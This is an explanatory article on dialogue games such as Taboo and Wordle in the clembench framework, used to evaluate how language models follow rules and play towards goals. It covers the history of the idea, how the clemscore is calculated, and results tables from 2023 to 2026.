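# Conversational games as tests of how language models follow instructions and pursue goals

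## What dialogue games are and why language models are made to play them

A dialogue game is an activity with rules in which players try to reach a set goal mainly by talking. Since about 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play such games. A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In a dialogue game, the prompt, which is the text that a user or program gives the model, contains the rules, and researchers test how well the model then plays.

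In the party game Taboo, for example, a describer gets a card with a target word and a few related words, and has to get a partner to say the target without using any word on the card. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example with human players, in which the target is "ugly" and the forbidden words are "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer begins, "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." The guesser tries "eyesore". The describer replies that the word is more about the quality of a person or thing than about a nuisance, and the guesser says "ugly". The first clue and the wrong guess also occur in a real episode in which one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, played both parts.

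Even this short exchange is demanding for both players. The describer must understand the concept well enough to explain it without the words that come most readily. "Not pleasing" is very close to the forbidden word "displeasing", and a strict referee might have stopped the clue, since the fuller rules that Schlangen and colleagues print for another episode also forbid parts of the listed words. The guesser must get from a loose definition to a single word. The second clue defines almost nothing on its own, so it helps only a player who combines it with the first clue and the fact that "eyesore" was wrong. When models play, they must also follow a set format. A clue must start with "CLUE:", and a guess must start with "GUESS:" and contain one word.

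This line of research uses the definition of a dialogue game from Schlangen (2023), *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*. A dialogue game is a constructed activity with a beginning and an end, in which the players try to reach a predetermined goal state, primarily by producing and understanding language. The activity doesn't have to be fun, and Schlangen points out that booking a train ticket would qualify.

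Schlangen uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's account of what makes such an activity a game. A game has a goal that can be stated without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a net, and players accept rules that make the goal harder to reach than necessary, such as a ban on carrying the ball there. In Taboo, getting a partner to say "ugly" would be trivial if the player could say the word first, but the rules forbid this, so they conflict with the goal from the first move.

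### What single-turn tests leave out

Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The model usually answers each question in one turn, meaning a single contribution by one party. Schlangen gives the example of a short passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, followed by the question of whether it is a Pepsi product. The reference answer is "no". The next question is about something else, and the model's answer about root beer has no effect on it.

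Schlangen's main complaint is that conversation does not work like a set of independent items. Each act of understanding in a conversation is part of a larger effort to get something done, so a reply can be correct English, even true, and still be useless at that point. A test made of independent items cannot detect this kind of failure. Using recorded conversations as the test set does not solve the problem either. After the guess "eyesore", a dozen different second clues would work, so the one that some speaker happened to give is a poor standard for judging the others. Whether a clue is good depends on what the partner does with it, so the test needs a partner.

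Schlangen has a further argument, about what a test score licenses us to conclude. A person who sits a language exam has a life full of ordinary talk outside the exam room. The exam measures a specialised skill, and everyone takes the rest for granted. A computer program has no such background, so a good exam result leaves open whether the program could hold up its end of an exchange. Question-answering sets also tend to mix language ability with recall of facts, whereas the designer of a game can limit how much the players need to know about the world. (Taboo, which leans on vocabulary, is not the best advertisement for this last point. Games about small grids of symbols do better.)

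A constructed game gives a model a goal to pursue without most of the other demands of a useful real-world activity. Schlangen argues against using a household robot that helps assemble flat-packed furniture as a test, because such a robot was far out of reach in 2023 and the task would mix language with physical skill.

The way language models are trained gives another reason to expect that games might reveal something new. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) observes that models have traditionally learned from isolated pairs of an instruction and a response. A player in a game has to take in the current state, make a valid move, absorb the feedback and follow a protocol throughout. A model that responds well to single instructions may not be able to do all this.

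### Three kinds of evaluation

Preference-based evaluation is already an interactive alternative to static benchmarks. Users send a request of their own to two models at once and choose the reply they prefer, and the choices of many users produce a ranking. LM Arena is the best-known site of this kind. clembench is a game framework that a group at the University of Potsdam has run since 2023. Its web page, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, presents games as a way to combine the control of static benchmarks with the interactivity of chat.

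| | Static benchmark | Preference-based evaluation | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | High: the questions are fixed | Low: users bring their own requests | High: games, prompts and problems are fixed |
| Interactivity | Usually a single turn | As many turns as the user wants | Several turns in many games |
| Repeatability | High | Low: results depend on who takes part | Fairly high: no human players or judges |
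| Reference answers | Necessary | Unnecessary: users' choices decide | Unnecessary: a program checks whether the players reached the goal |

The games need no reference answers in the sense that nobody has to write a clue or conversation in advance to compare with what the players produce. Taboo does have a right answer, the target word, but new test problems are still easy to create. Results may not be exactly repeatable, because a company can change a commercial model without notice, and even an unchanged model may not give exactly the same reply twice.

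The table makes games look slightly better than they should because it has no row for realism. People who compare chatbots on LM Arena ask about things they want to know or want done, and few people need a chatbot to describe "ugly" without using certain words. Schlangen and colleagues therefore propose games as a complement to the older methods, and some evidence supports using them this way. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared games such as Taboo with large question-answering benchmarks and found that games were better at distinguishing models of different quality. Scores on tests of causal and logical reasoning correlated with results on both. Scores on tests of social and emotional skills correlated more with results on games, which is roughly what one would hope for from a test that involves a partner.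 Schlangen also co-wrote this study, so it is not fully independent evidence.

### Where the idea came from

The name alludes to the "language-games" of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". Knowing what "slab" means here is knowing what to do when the builder calls it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, the notion of a language-game was meant to emphasize that speaking is part of an activity and follows rules, though not always strict ones. Wittgenstein never defined the term, and he applied it to things like telling a joke and giving thanks. Dialogue games are based on the same idea that understanding language means being able to do something with it, but they add the fixed rules and definite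 goal needed for measurement.

David Lewis gave a precise model of communication as a game in *Convention* (1969). *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains it with the story of Paul Revere's lanterns. The sender, the sexton of a Boston church, can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea but can only hang up lanterns. The receiver, Revere, can prepare the defences but sees only the lanterns. The sender's rule maps states of the world to signs, and the receiver's rule maps signs to acts. Together, the rules map states to acts, and both men benefit when the act matches the state.

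Suppose that land and sea are equally likely and that each man scores 1 if the defence fits the attack and 0 if it does not. With the code "one if by land, two if by sea" they score 1 every time. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, it carries no information, and Revere can do no better than prepare for the same route every time, which gives an average score of 1/2. Both arrangements can be Nash equilibria, meaning that neither man gains by changing only his own rule. So even players who want the same thing communicate well only if their rules fit each other.

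By then, psychologists had been running a richer version of this with people for some years. In a reference game, one player describes an object so that another can pick it out. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) recounts the experiments that Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published in 1964 and 1966. Participants repeatedly described the same four odd abstract figures so that a partner could put them in the right order. One figure started out as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended up as "the martini". When the partner gave feedback, descriptions shrank from ten words to two on average. When participants spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener, descriptions did not shrink. In a list of isolated descriptions, "the martini" would look like a mistake, but the experiments show clearly that what counts as a good move depends on the moves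 before it and on the partner's reactions.

Computer dialogue games began with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1972 program, which conversed about a simulated world of toy blocks. Schlangen, who counts it as a dialogue game, repeats the warning that critics drew from it. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that a block world "approximates" a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". A game can be so simple that it removes the difficulty it was supposed to test, and this concern applies to every game in the field.

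*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the present method. It generates text adventures, in which a player reads descriptions of rooms and types commands such as "open mailbox". The software builds the world, sets a quest, tracks the state and gives rewards, which is most of what an automatic game-based test needs. However, the player interacted with a simulated world and had no conversational partner. The player was also a specialist agent that had to learn the game by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. To make this feasible, Côté and colleagues limited commands to a fixed vocabulary and a simple verb-and-object pattern. Even so, they described hand-written adventures such as *Zork* as beyond the learning algorithms of the day.

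### One model, any role

It was not obvious that a language model could take the specialist's place, because a model that has only learned to predict text has no evident goal of winning anything. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that prediction can nonetheless produce something like goal-directed speech. People form an intention to communicate something based on their beliefs and desires, and then write text to carry it out. The training data contain only the text. But a model that can infer from the start of a document what its author probably believes and wants will predict the rest of it better, so training should favour models that represent authors' beliefs and desires.

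Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe both. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A linear classifier could recover the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for articles by the first type of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no coherent set of beliefs, since its articles contradict one another, but it can write as an author who has one.

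A toy network is much simpler than a chatbot, and Andreas claimed only that models sometimes form partial representations of this kind. In one of the paper's samples, from a 2022 model, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet she then recalls that her mother always made it for her. How well a given model simulates an agent is therefore an open empirical question. Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) addressed it in *clembench* by combining the two proposals. If language models can simulate agents with beliefs and goals, and if dialogue games call on those beliefs and goals, then games should show how good the simulation is.

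Schlangen noted in 2023 that two programs cannot learn a human language just by playing against each other, because there must first be a competent speaker to learn from. General-purpose language models removed this practical obstacle because they can already use the language before they start playing. Most have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, so they tend to do what a prompt asks instead of merely continuing it. Researchers therefore don't have to train a model specifically to play a word game such as Taboo. They can tell a model in plain English that it is the describer, tell the same model under a separate prompt that it is the guesser, and let a program called the game master carry messages between the two. For people, learning the rules, agreeing to play and playing are separate steps, as Schlangen and colleagues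 remark, whereas for a model the prompt has to do all of this at once.

In tests in 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that the best models of the time were generally good at following a game's instructions, and that this ability separated newer models from GPT-3. They thought the likely cause was instruction tuning together with training on human feedback. This explanation is plausible, but they could not isolate this cause because all nine models they tested, including the GPT-3 version, had undergone some instruction tuning.

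The method tests separately whether a model follows the rules and whether it plays towards the goal. To keep the two apart, Chalamalasetti and colleagues write prompts that specify the form of a move but leave its content and any sensible strategy to the player. In Taboo, for example, a guesser who answers "eyesore" a second time wastes a turn without breaking a rule. A describer who offers "unattractive" as a clue for "ugly" does break the rules, even though the partner would very likely guess the word.

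## How a game is run and scored

The software behind clembench logs every message in a game. Schlangen and colleagues print the log of a short Taboo episode that shows how clembench separates following the rules from playing well. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B played both parts. The target word was "winter", and the forbidden words were "cold", "snow" and "season".

### One episode, step by step

Taboo has two prompt templates, one for each role. The describer's template has gaps for the target word, the forbidden words and the maximum number of guesses, which the software fills in. The completed prompt gives the describer all the rules, including how the game ends. A describer who uses a forbidden word loses, and both players win if the guesser finds the word within three tries.

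Llama's clue was "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures." Before passing it on, the game master addressed two log entries to itself. One records that the game can continue. The other is a copy of the clue in lower case, without the "CLUE:" tag and the full stop, which makes it easier to compare with the forbidden words. The clue contains none of those words.

The game master prompted the guesser only after this. This second prompt contains the guesser's rules, with the clue at the end, but not the target or the forbidden words. The same model plays both roles, but as guesser it has no access to the describer's prompt. It answered "GUESS: Winter". The game master reduced this to "winter", found that it matched the target and ended the game. A correct first guess earns the full 100 points. If the guess had been wrong, the game master would have passed it on to the describer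 and asked for another clue.

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, write such a record as a sequence. If S is the state of the game, C the text that a player sees and R the player's reply, an episode with players A and B begins

S₀, C₁(A), R₁(A), S₀′, C₁(B), R₁(B), S₁, …

and ends in either a final state or an abort state. Here C₁(A) is the describer's prompt, R₁(A) is the reply with the clue, and C₁(B) is the guesser's prompt with the clue added. Player B never sees R₁(A) itself, only what the game master has copied from it into C₁(B), so one player cannot slip the other anything that has not gone through the program.

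Many episodes go wrong at the point where the game master checks a reply. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and learns after each attempt which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere and which do not occur. In one variant the player also gets a clue. In a 2023 episode with the clue "display", OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed "screen". The game master pointed out that the word should have exactly five letters and asked again, GPT-4 offered "panel", and the episode went on. Chalamalasetti and colleagues usually allowed two retries for a word of the wrong length or a reply in the wrong format. If a guess had five letters but wasn't on the game's word list, the game master kept asking until the player gave one that was listed.

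The checks can end an episode that was going well. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) includes a Wordle episode played by Qwen3.5-2B, a small model Li had trained on successful games. The target was "grind". After guessing "slate" and "crane", the model correctly worked out that "r" and "n" were in the right places. It then guessed "ringer", which has six letters, so the game master aborted the episode. The percentage played counts this episode the same as one in which a model produces gibberish from the first turn.

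Some format errors are easy to correct. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that, in a game about booking a trip, repeating a question with "Please answer this question carefully" was sometimes enough to get a correctly labelled answer, even though the model could not see its earlier mistake. The number of retries a game allows therefore affects how well a model appears to follow instructions.

The Taboo prompt describes using a forbidden word as a loss, but Chalamalasetti and colleagues define an aborted Taboo episode as one in which any player broke the rules. They suggest the ban on certain words as a reason why GPT-4 failed to complete some episodes, so the percentage played in Taboo reflects more than formatting. The classification also affects the quality score, because lost episodes lower it and aborted episodes are excluded from it.

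### Games, instances, experiments and episodes

Taboo is a game, "winter" with its three forbidden words is an instance of it, and one play-through of that instance by Llama is an episode. GPT-4 playing the same instance is another episode. Both models get identical prompts, so their results are comparable.

An experiment is a group of instances within a game. For Taboo, Chalamalasetti and colleagues sorted English words by how often they occur on the web and drew target words from frequent, medium and rare groups. They took the forbidden words from a thesaurus, sampling across the target's different meanings. The results cover 59 instances, about 20 from each group.

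Grouping the instances in this way makes it possible to see what a model finds hard. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, completed 75% of its episodes both with frequent words and with rare ones. Its quality score, however, fell from 86.67 to 56.67. Rare words made it worse at getting the word across and no worse at keeping to the rules, which is good evidence that the two measures pick up different things. (The medium group is less tidy: GPT-3.5 completed only 58% of those episodes.)

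The meaning of "experiment" has changed across the original papers. In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues defined it as a choice of players for a set of instances, although they also used the word for the frequency groups. Schlangen and colleagues use it for the set of instances. It has the same meaning in LM Playschool, a 2026 competition in which teams try to improve models using dialogue games.

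### Scoring by program and scoring by referee

Fixed code made every decision in the "winter" episode. Some other frameworks use a referee model, a language model that reads a conversation and grades it. In Sotopia, a framework for testing social skills, models play characters in social situations, and a language model rates how they did. *clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024) describes these interactions as free-form, which is why they need a referee. If one character wants to borrow money from a friend without harming the friendship, a program could search the last message for a sum of money, but it could not tell whether the friend now felt used.

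A program can judge anything its designer can state as an exact condition, such as whether a reply has the right tag, a clue contains a forbidden word, or two grids match. It always gives the same transcript the same score. Horst and colleagues call this kind of feedback objective, in contrast to the subjective judgement of a learned model. A referee model can misjudge a conversation and may score fluent writing above effective writing. Replacing it with a newer model also changes the scoring standard for everyone.

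Still, the people who write the programs can make mistakes. In 2024, Beyer and colleagues corrected some of clembench's parsing and scoring rules and created new instances for all of its games. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 60.90 in November 2023 but 51.09 in May 2024. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the corrections and how much from the new instances, but scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable either way.

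Programs also miss a lot that a human opponent would object to. The clue "rhymes with splinter" would probably pass the checks for "winter", although it explains nothing about the word's meaning. The game master has no measure of a clue's quality other than whether the guesser succeeds, so the score reflects both players' performance. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures cannot separate the describer's contribution from the guesser's, so the choice of partner matters.

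### What a quality score measures

Each game has its own quality score. The 2023 version of clembench had five games, or seven counting the three versions of Wordle separately.

| Game | What the players do | Quality score of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One describes a word, the other guesses it | 100 divided by the number of guesses; 0 after three wrong guesses |
| Wordle (plain, with a clue, with a clue and a critic) | One guesses a five-letter word; in the third version another player comments on each guess first | 100 divided by the number of guesses; 0 after six wrong guesses |
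| Drawing | One describes a grid of symbols, the other reproduces it | F1 score of the copy |
| Reference game | One describes one of three grids, the other picks it out | 100 if the choice is right, 0 if not |
| Private/shared | One answers questions about, for example, a trip; the game master also asks what the questioner already knows | Harmonic mean of two accuracy measures |

The F1 score in the drawing game is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the cells the second player filled in that are correct, and recall is the share of the target's filled cells that the second player got right. If the target has ten filled cells and the copy has eight, of which six are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and the score is about 67 out of 100.

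The game master's side questions in Private/shared have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the travel agent knows how the customer wants to travel, so a player who guessed would often be right. To correct for this, Chalamalasetti and colleagues score these answers with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. They then take the harmonic mean of kappa and the accuracy of the player's answers in the main conversation. This mean is low whenever either part is low, so a player who loses track of what the partner knows gets a low score even after filling in the form perfectly.

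All these scores run from 0 to 100, but the same score means different things in different games. A player who solves every Wordle on the fourth guess, a respectable result, gets 25. A player who picks grids at random in the reference game gets about 33, as Beyer and colleagues note. Averaging scores across games treats them as if they were in the same unit.

The software also records details that do not count toward the main score. In Wordle, it scores how close each guess is to the target, giving five points for each letter in the right place and three for each letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, up to 25. These scores can show whether a losing player's guesses were getting closer. For every game, the software counts how many of the game master's requests got a usable reply.

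### From quality scores to the clemscore

To compare models overall, clembench combines two averages. For each game, it computes the percentage of episodes that the model completed and the mean quality score of those episodes. It averages each figure over the games and multiplies the results:

clemscore = mean quality score × mean percentage played / 100

The averages are taken over games, so a game with 50 instances counts the same as one with 30. In the 2023 version, though, Wordle made up three sevenths of the total.

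Chalamalasetti and colleagues' main table gives figures for GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Vicuna-13b, a small model with public weights. Each model played with a copy of itself. The means and clemscores in the last two rows can be calculated from the figures above them.

| | GPT-4: played (%) | GPT-4: quality | Claude v1.3: played (%) | Claude v1.3: quality | Vicuna-13b: played (%) | Vicuna-13b: quality |
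|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 94.92 | 76.19 | 76.92 | 68.75 | 5.08 | 100 |
| Wordle | 100 | 3.67 | 100 | 0 | 56.67 | 0 |
| Wordle with clue | 100 | 49.67 | 100 | 30.56 | 13.33 | 25 |
| Wordle with clue and critic | 100 | 49.11 | 46.43 | 30.77 | 20 | 0 |
| Drawing | 77.5 | 89.06 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Reference game | 100 | 75 | 100 | 82.5 | 0 | none |
| Private/shared | 100 | 90.79 | 100 | 84.87 | 0 | none |
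| Mean | 96.06 | 61.93 | 74.76 | 49.58 | 13.58 | 31.25 |
| Clemscore | 59.49 | | 37.06 | | 4.24 | |

GPT-4's seven quality scores add up to 433.49, which gives a mean of 61.93. Its percentages played add up to 672.42, for a mean of 96.06. The product is 61.93 × 0.9606 = 59.49, the score that Beyer and colleagues list for June 2023. (The original paper's prose gives 60.59 as the best average quality, but only the table's figures lead to the published score.)

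The two averages are more informative than their product. In 2023, GPT-4 followed the rules almost all the time and lost nearly all its points through weak play, above all in plain Wordle. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* reports the opposite pattern for Qwen3.5-2B, a much newer but very small model, before any extra training. It completed 28.57% of episodes, with a mean quality of 41.70 in those episodes, for an overall score of 11.91. Its mean quality was not far below GPT-3.5's 43.12 in 2023, although the comparison is loose because the games and instances have changed since then.

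### Three effects of the formula

Vicuna has the highest Taboo quality score in the table, a perfect 100, but it completed only three of 59 episodes. The quality score covers only completed episodes, and Vicuna guessed the word at the first attempt in all three. These three were not a fair sample, because two had target words from the frequent group, one had a word from the medium group, and none had a rare word.

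Falcon-40b, another model with public weights, completed one episode of Wordle with a clue, scoring 50, and one with a clue and a critic, scoring 100. Its mean quality was therefore 75, well above GPT-4's 61.93. But the clemscore also accounts for the share of episodes completed, which averaged less than 1% for Falcon, so its clemscore was 0.71.

Multiplying by the percentage played is therefore a sensible but incomplete safeguard. Without its three Taboo successes, Vicuna would have had a clemscore of 1.07 instead of 4.24. The same problem can affect comparisons of one model before and after training. The organisers of LM Playschool tested the final version of Li's Qwen model on hidden games that it had not practised. After training, the percentage played fell from 35.19 to 33.08, but mean quality rose from 10.56 to 23.81, so the clemscore more than doubled, from 3.72 to 7.88. The model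 may have played better, or it may have dropped out of episodes that it would have lost, and the overall score does not show which.

A game that a model never completes also does not count toward the model's mean quality score. Claude aborted all its drawing episodes, so it has no quality score for drawing, and its mean quality of 49.58 comes from the other six games. The formula printed by Chalamalasetti and colleagues divides by the number of all games in both halves, but one gets the published score of 37.06 only by dividing the quality scores by six. Li (2026) states the rule explicitly and treats quality as undefined for a game without a completed episode.

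If drawing counted as zero, Claude's mean quality would be 42.49 and its clemscore about 31.8. One reason to leave drawing out is that the percentage played already includes a zero for it, so a second zero would penalize the same failure twice. But under this rule, completing one more episode can lower a model's score. If Claude had completed just one of the 40 drawing episodes and got every cell wrong, its mean percentage played would have risen slightly, to 75.12, but drawing would have had a quality score of 0, and the clemscore would have dropped by about five points, from 37.06 to 31.92.

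The third effect comes from taking the two averages before multiplying. The alternative is to multiply quality by the proportion played within each game and then average the products, which amounts to giving every aborted episode a score of zero. The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a model completes every episode of one game but loses them all, and completes only a tenth of the episodes of another game but wins those with full marks. Its mean percentage played is 55 and its mean quality is 50, so its clemscore is 27.5. Under the alternative, it would get 0 for the first game and 10 for the second, an average of 5.

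Vicuna's results look much like this. It completed over half of its plain Wordle episodes but solved none, and these completions gave more weight to its three wins in Taboo. When every game has a quality score, the gap between the two methods is exactly the covariance, across games, between the proportion played and the quality score. The clemscore is the higher of the two when a model tends to get its best quality scores in the games it completes least often. GPT-4 gained about a point this way because drawing, its second-best game, was also the one it aborted most.

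The table below applies both alternatives to the 2023 figures.

| Model | Clemscore | With zero quality for a game never completed | With a zero for every aborted episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.49 | 59.49 | 58.51 |
| Claude v1.3 | 37.06 | 31.77 | 37.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.02 | 37.02 | 35.31 |
| Vicuna-13b | 4.24 | 2.43 | 1.20 |

GPT-4 comes first and Vicuna last under every method, but the order of Claude and GPT-3.5 depends on the method used. They are level on the clemscore, GPT-3.5 leads by five points in the next column, and Claude leads by two and a half in the last. None of these methods is obviously the right one, so a gap of a few points between two clemscores means little without the figures for each game, which clembench also publishes.

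### Size and running cost

The 2023 benchmark took more than 600 minutes per model on average, mostly because the companies' servers were slow to respond, and cost around $50 in fees. Version 2.0, the text benchmark that Schlangen and colleagues describe in 2025, has 14 games with 817 instances. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) finishes them in about 360 minutes on two Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly 26 seconds per episode. A separate benchmark with images has five games and 560 instances, and a model with 40 billion parameters takes about as long to finish it on one A100. Small research groups can afford this and know the cost in advance, whereas a ranking based on users' votes keeps needing more votes.

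As of 2026, the *clemcore* page on PyPI, where anyone can install the software, still lists version 2.0, which has 14 of the collection's 26 game specifications. Four separate commands play the episodes, score each one, compute the overall results and turn the logs into readable transcripts. Because scoring is a separate step, researchers can in principle correct a scoring rule and apply it to old logs. A mistake in the rules for checking replies takes more work to fix, because those rules determined which episodes continued, so the models have to play again.

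The software treats a human player as one more model, connected through a chat page, so people can play the same instances under the same game master. Many games can generate new instances automatically, though Taboo needs some manual work on its word lists. Schlangen and colleagues estimate that a simple new game can take as little as two to three hours to build.

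## What completed games show about instruction following

How well the percentage played measures instruction following depends on which mistakes end episodes. A model may break a rule of the game, such as by using a forbidden word in a Taboo clue, or it may only get the layout of a reply wrong.

### How players break the rules

A missing or wrong tag is enough to end an episode. In a Taboo episode that Chalamalasetti and colleagues printed in 2023, the game master aborted the game because the describer's clue for "Israel" did not begin with "CLUE:". In the reference game, the second player has to reply "Answer:" followed by "first", "second" or "third". Vicuna replied "The expression refers to the first grid. Ok. Now do this", which ended the episode even though its choice was clear. Wrong tags also caused most of the aborted episodes in Private/shared, where the player needs one tag for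 the travel agent and another for the game master.

In one Wordle episode, GPT-3.5 played both the guesser and the critic, and the clue was "uneven". The guess "lumpy" had shown that the word ended in "y". GPT-3.5 next proposed "gravy", and the critic objected that this did not match the clue. The guesser then submitted "crinkl" and explained that it was not a valid English word and that it would try another guess. The game master aborted the episode because "crinkl" has six letters instead of five. The correction came after the guess, and a language model cannot take back text it has already written.

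A forbidden word in a Taboo clue is a more serious mistake than a formatting error, because fixing the layout would not make the clue legal. A player can also decline to move. For example, Luminous, a model from Aleph Alpha, output an apology for being unable to describe the grid.

Some players write the other side's turns as well as their own. In the drawing game, the describer should give one instruction and wait for the game master to ask, "What is your next instruction?" One grid had an R in every cell of the first and third columns. GPT-4 gave correct instructions for both columns in a single turn, writing the game master's question itself after each one, and finished with "DONE". GPT-3.5 gave one instruction, as the rules require, but that instruction put an R in the fifth column, which was empty in the grid.

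The totals show the same contrast. GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of its drawing episodes with a quality score of 60.28, while GPT-4 completed 77.5% with a score of 89.06. The whole difference in completion comes from grids with a regular pattern. GPT-3.5 completed all of these and GPT-4 completed 60%, while both completed 95% of the random grids. A pattern takes only two or three instructions to describe, which probably makes a model more likely to write them all at once. The prompt may also have encouraged this. It includes an instruction to wait, but its worked examples print the whole exchange, including the game master's questions, and GPT-4's reply looks just like them.

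### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

A 2023 comparison of two OpenAI models gives the clearest early evidence that models can differ in how well they follow a game's rules while showing similar skill at playing it. In Taboo, GPT-3 completed 28.8% of its episodes (17 of 59) and GPT-3.5 completed 69.5% (41 of 59), but their quality scores were similar, at 76.47 and 71.95. Chalamalasetti and colleagues see this as support for their view that training on human feedback caused the difference in completion, because GPT-3.5 is based on GPT-3 and the two should have similar knowledge of words.

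Rare words made up about the same share of completed episodes for both models (7 of 17 for GPT-3 and 15 of 41 for GPT-3.5), so GPT-3 did not complete only the easy episodes. The three versions of Wordle also fit the explanation, since completion rose by 33 to 57 points while quality stayed level or fell. The other games fit it less well. In drawing, the reference game and Private/shared, quality rose along with completion (from 14.1 to 72.83 in Private/shared), so whatever OpenAI changed between the two models improved more than instruction following.

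Models with public weights went through a similar change a little later. Beyer and colleagues found that the best of them trailed the best commercial model by 55 points on the clemscore in June 2023 and by 25 points in May 2024. They attributed the narrower gap partly to these models getting much better at keeping to the required format.

### Thirty languages in 2026

Testing a game in different languages can also separate following the format from playing well. Beyer and colleagues did this in 2024 with the reference game in nine languages. In Telugu, a version of GPT-4 followed the format well enough to complete 99.44% of its episodes, but its quality score was only 35.2, barely above the 33 expected from guessing.

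A much larger study, *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), followed in August 2026. It tested nine models on 14 clembench games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Each model played every role itself, in 400 episodes per language, or 380 in Chinese, which has no five-letter words for Wordle. The total was about 108,000 episodes.

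To adapt a game to a new language, the team had to translate the prompts, the feedback messages and the rules the game master uses to read replies. These must match, because a model can't give a valid reply if the prompt asks for one tag and the game master looks for another. GPT-5.2 translated the files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared them with the originals and corrected errors. Neither model played the games. Native speakers then checked the German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian versions, and the team applied what it learned from their corrections to all 30 languages. Four games also needed new word lists. For Taboo, the team took targets and forbidden words from ConceptNet, a public database of related concepts.

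The table gives the percentage played and then the quality score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are commercial models, and the other seven have public weights.

| Model | All 30 languages | English | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 / 91.8 | 98.1 / 93.6 | 92.9 / 91.3 | 99.8 / 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.2 / 87.5 | 94.1 / 89.6 | 85.9 / 88.9 | 87.4 / 86.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.0 / 71.0 | 88.4 / 74.3 | 76.4 / 53.0 | 82.3 / 55.2 |
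| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0 / 68.5 | 87.1 / 74.3 | 70.7 / 53.4 | 87.0 / 73.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 82.4 / 63.9 | 91.9 / 74.2 | 65.9 / 46.2 | 72.3 / 45.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 80.7 / 61.8 | 75.1 / 67.5 | 52.5 / 32.1 | 71.0 / 48.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 82.7 / 56.6 | 83.9 / 66.3 | 77.2 / 41.9 | 83.3 / 48.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 67.1 / 59.3 | 79.5 / 68.7 | 47.6 / 40.5 | 36.6 / 33.6 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 47.7 / 32.9 | 53.4 / 40.1 | 40.1 / 17.2 | 28.9 / 7.9 |

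Both commercial models had a higher clemscore than every open-weight model in every official EU language. The margin between the weaker commercial model and the best open one ranges from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. Rule-keeping accounts for very little of the average gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the best open model. Claude's completion rate was only about two percentage points higher, but its quality score was more than 16 points higher.

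Lower-ranked models fail in different ways. Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters but ranks below the far smaller Gemma and Qwen models on the clemscore. Its quality score is higher than Qwen's, but it falls behind because it aborts a third of its episodes.

Irish and Maltese are the hardest languages for the open models. Large public collections of web text contain fewer than two billion words of each, compared with roughly 35 trillion words of English. From English to Irish, the seven open models' average percentage played drops from 79.9 to 61.5, and their average quality score drops from 66.5 to 40.6. Having little text in a language therefore lowers both scores, but it lowers quality more. The difference is clearest for Qwen, which completes as many episodes in Maltese as in English but scores 18 points lower on quality.

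Hakimov and colleagues found that the open models' results across languages closely follow the amount of web text available in each language (a rank correlation of 0.72), while the commercial models' results are unrelated to it. They conclude that equal performance across languages is possible, but that public web text alone will not produce it. A language's economic weight, which they calculate from the GDP of the countries where it is official and the share of people who speak it, shows a similar but weaker pattern. A model's origin gives it only a limited advantage. GLM and Qwen both do best in Chinese, but GPT-5.4 still beats them in that language by 20 points or more.

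The smaller languages also cost more because companies charge by the token, and a word takes about 1.4 tokens in English and 3 in Maltese. Across all models, the median language other than English costs 31% more to run and scores 10% lower.

### Does a strict parser measure understanding?

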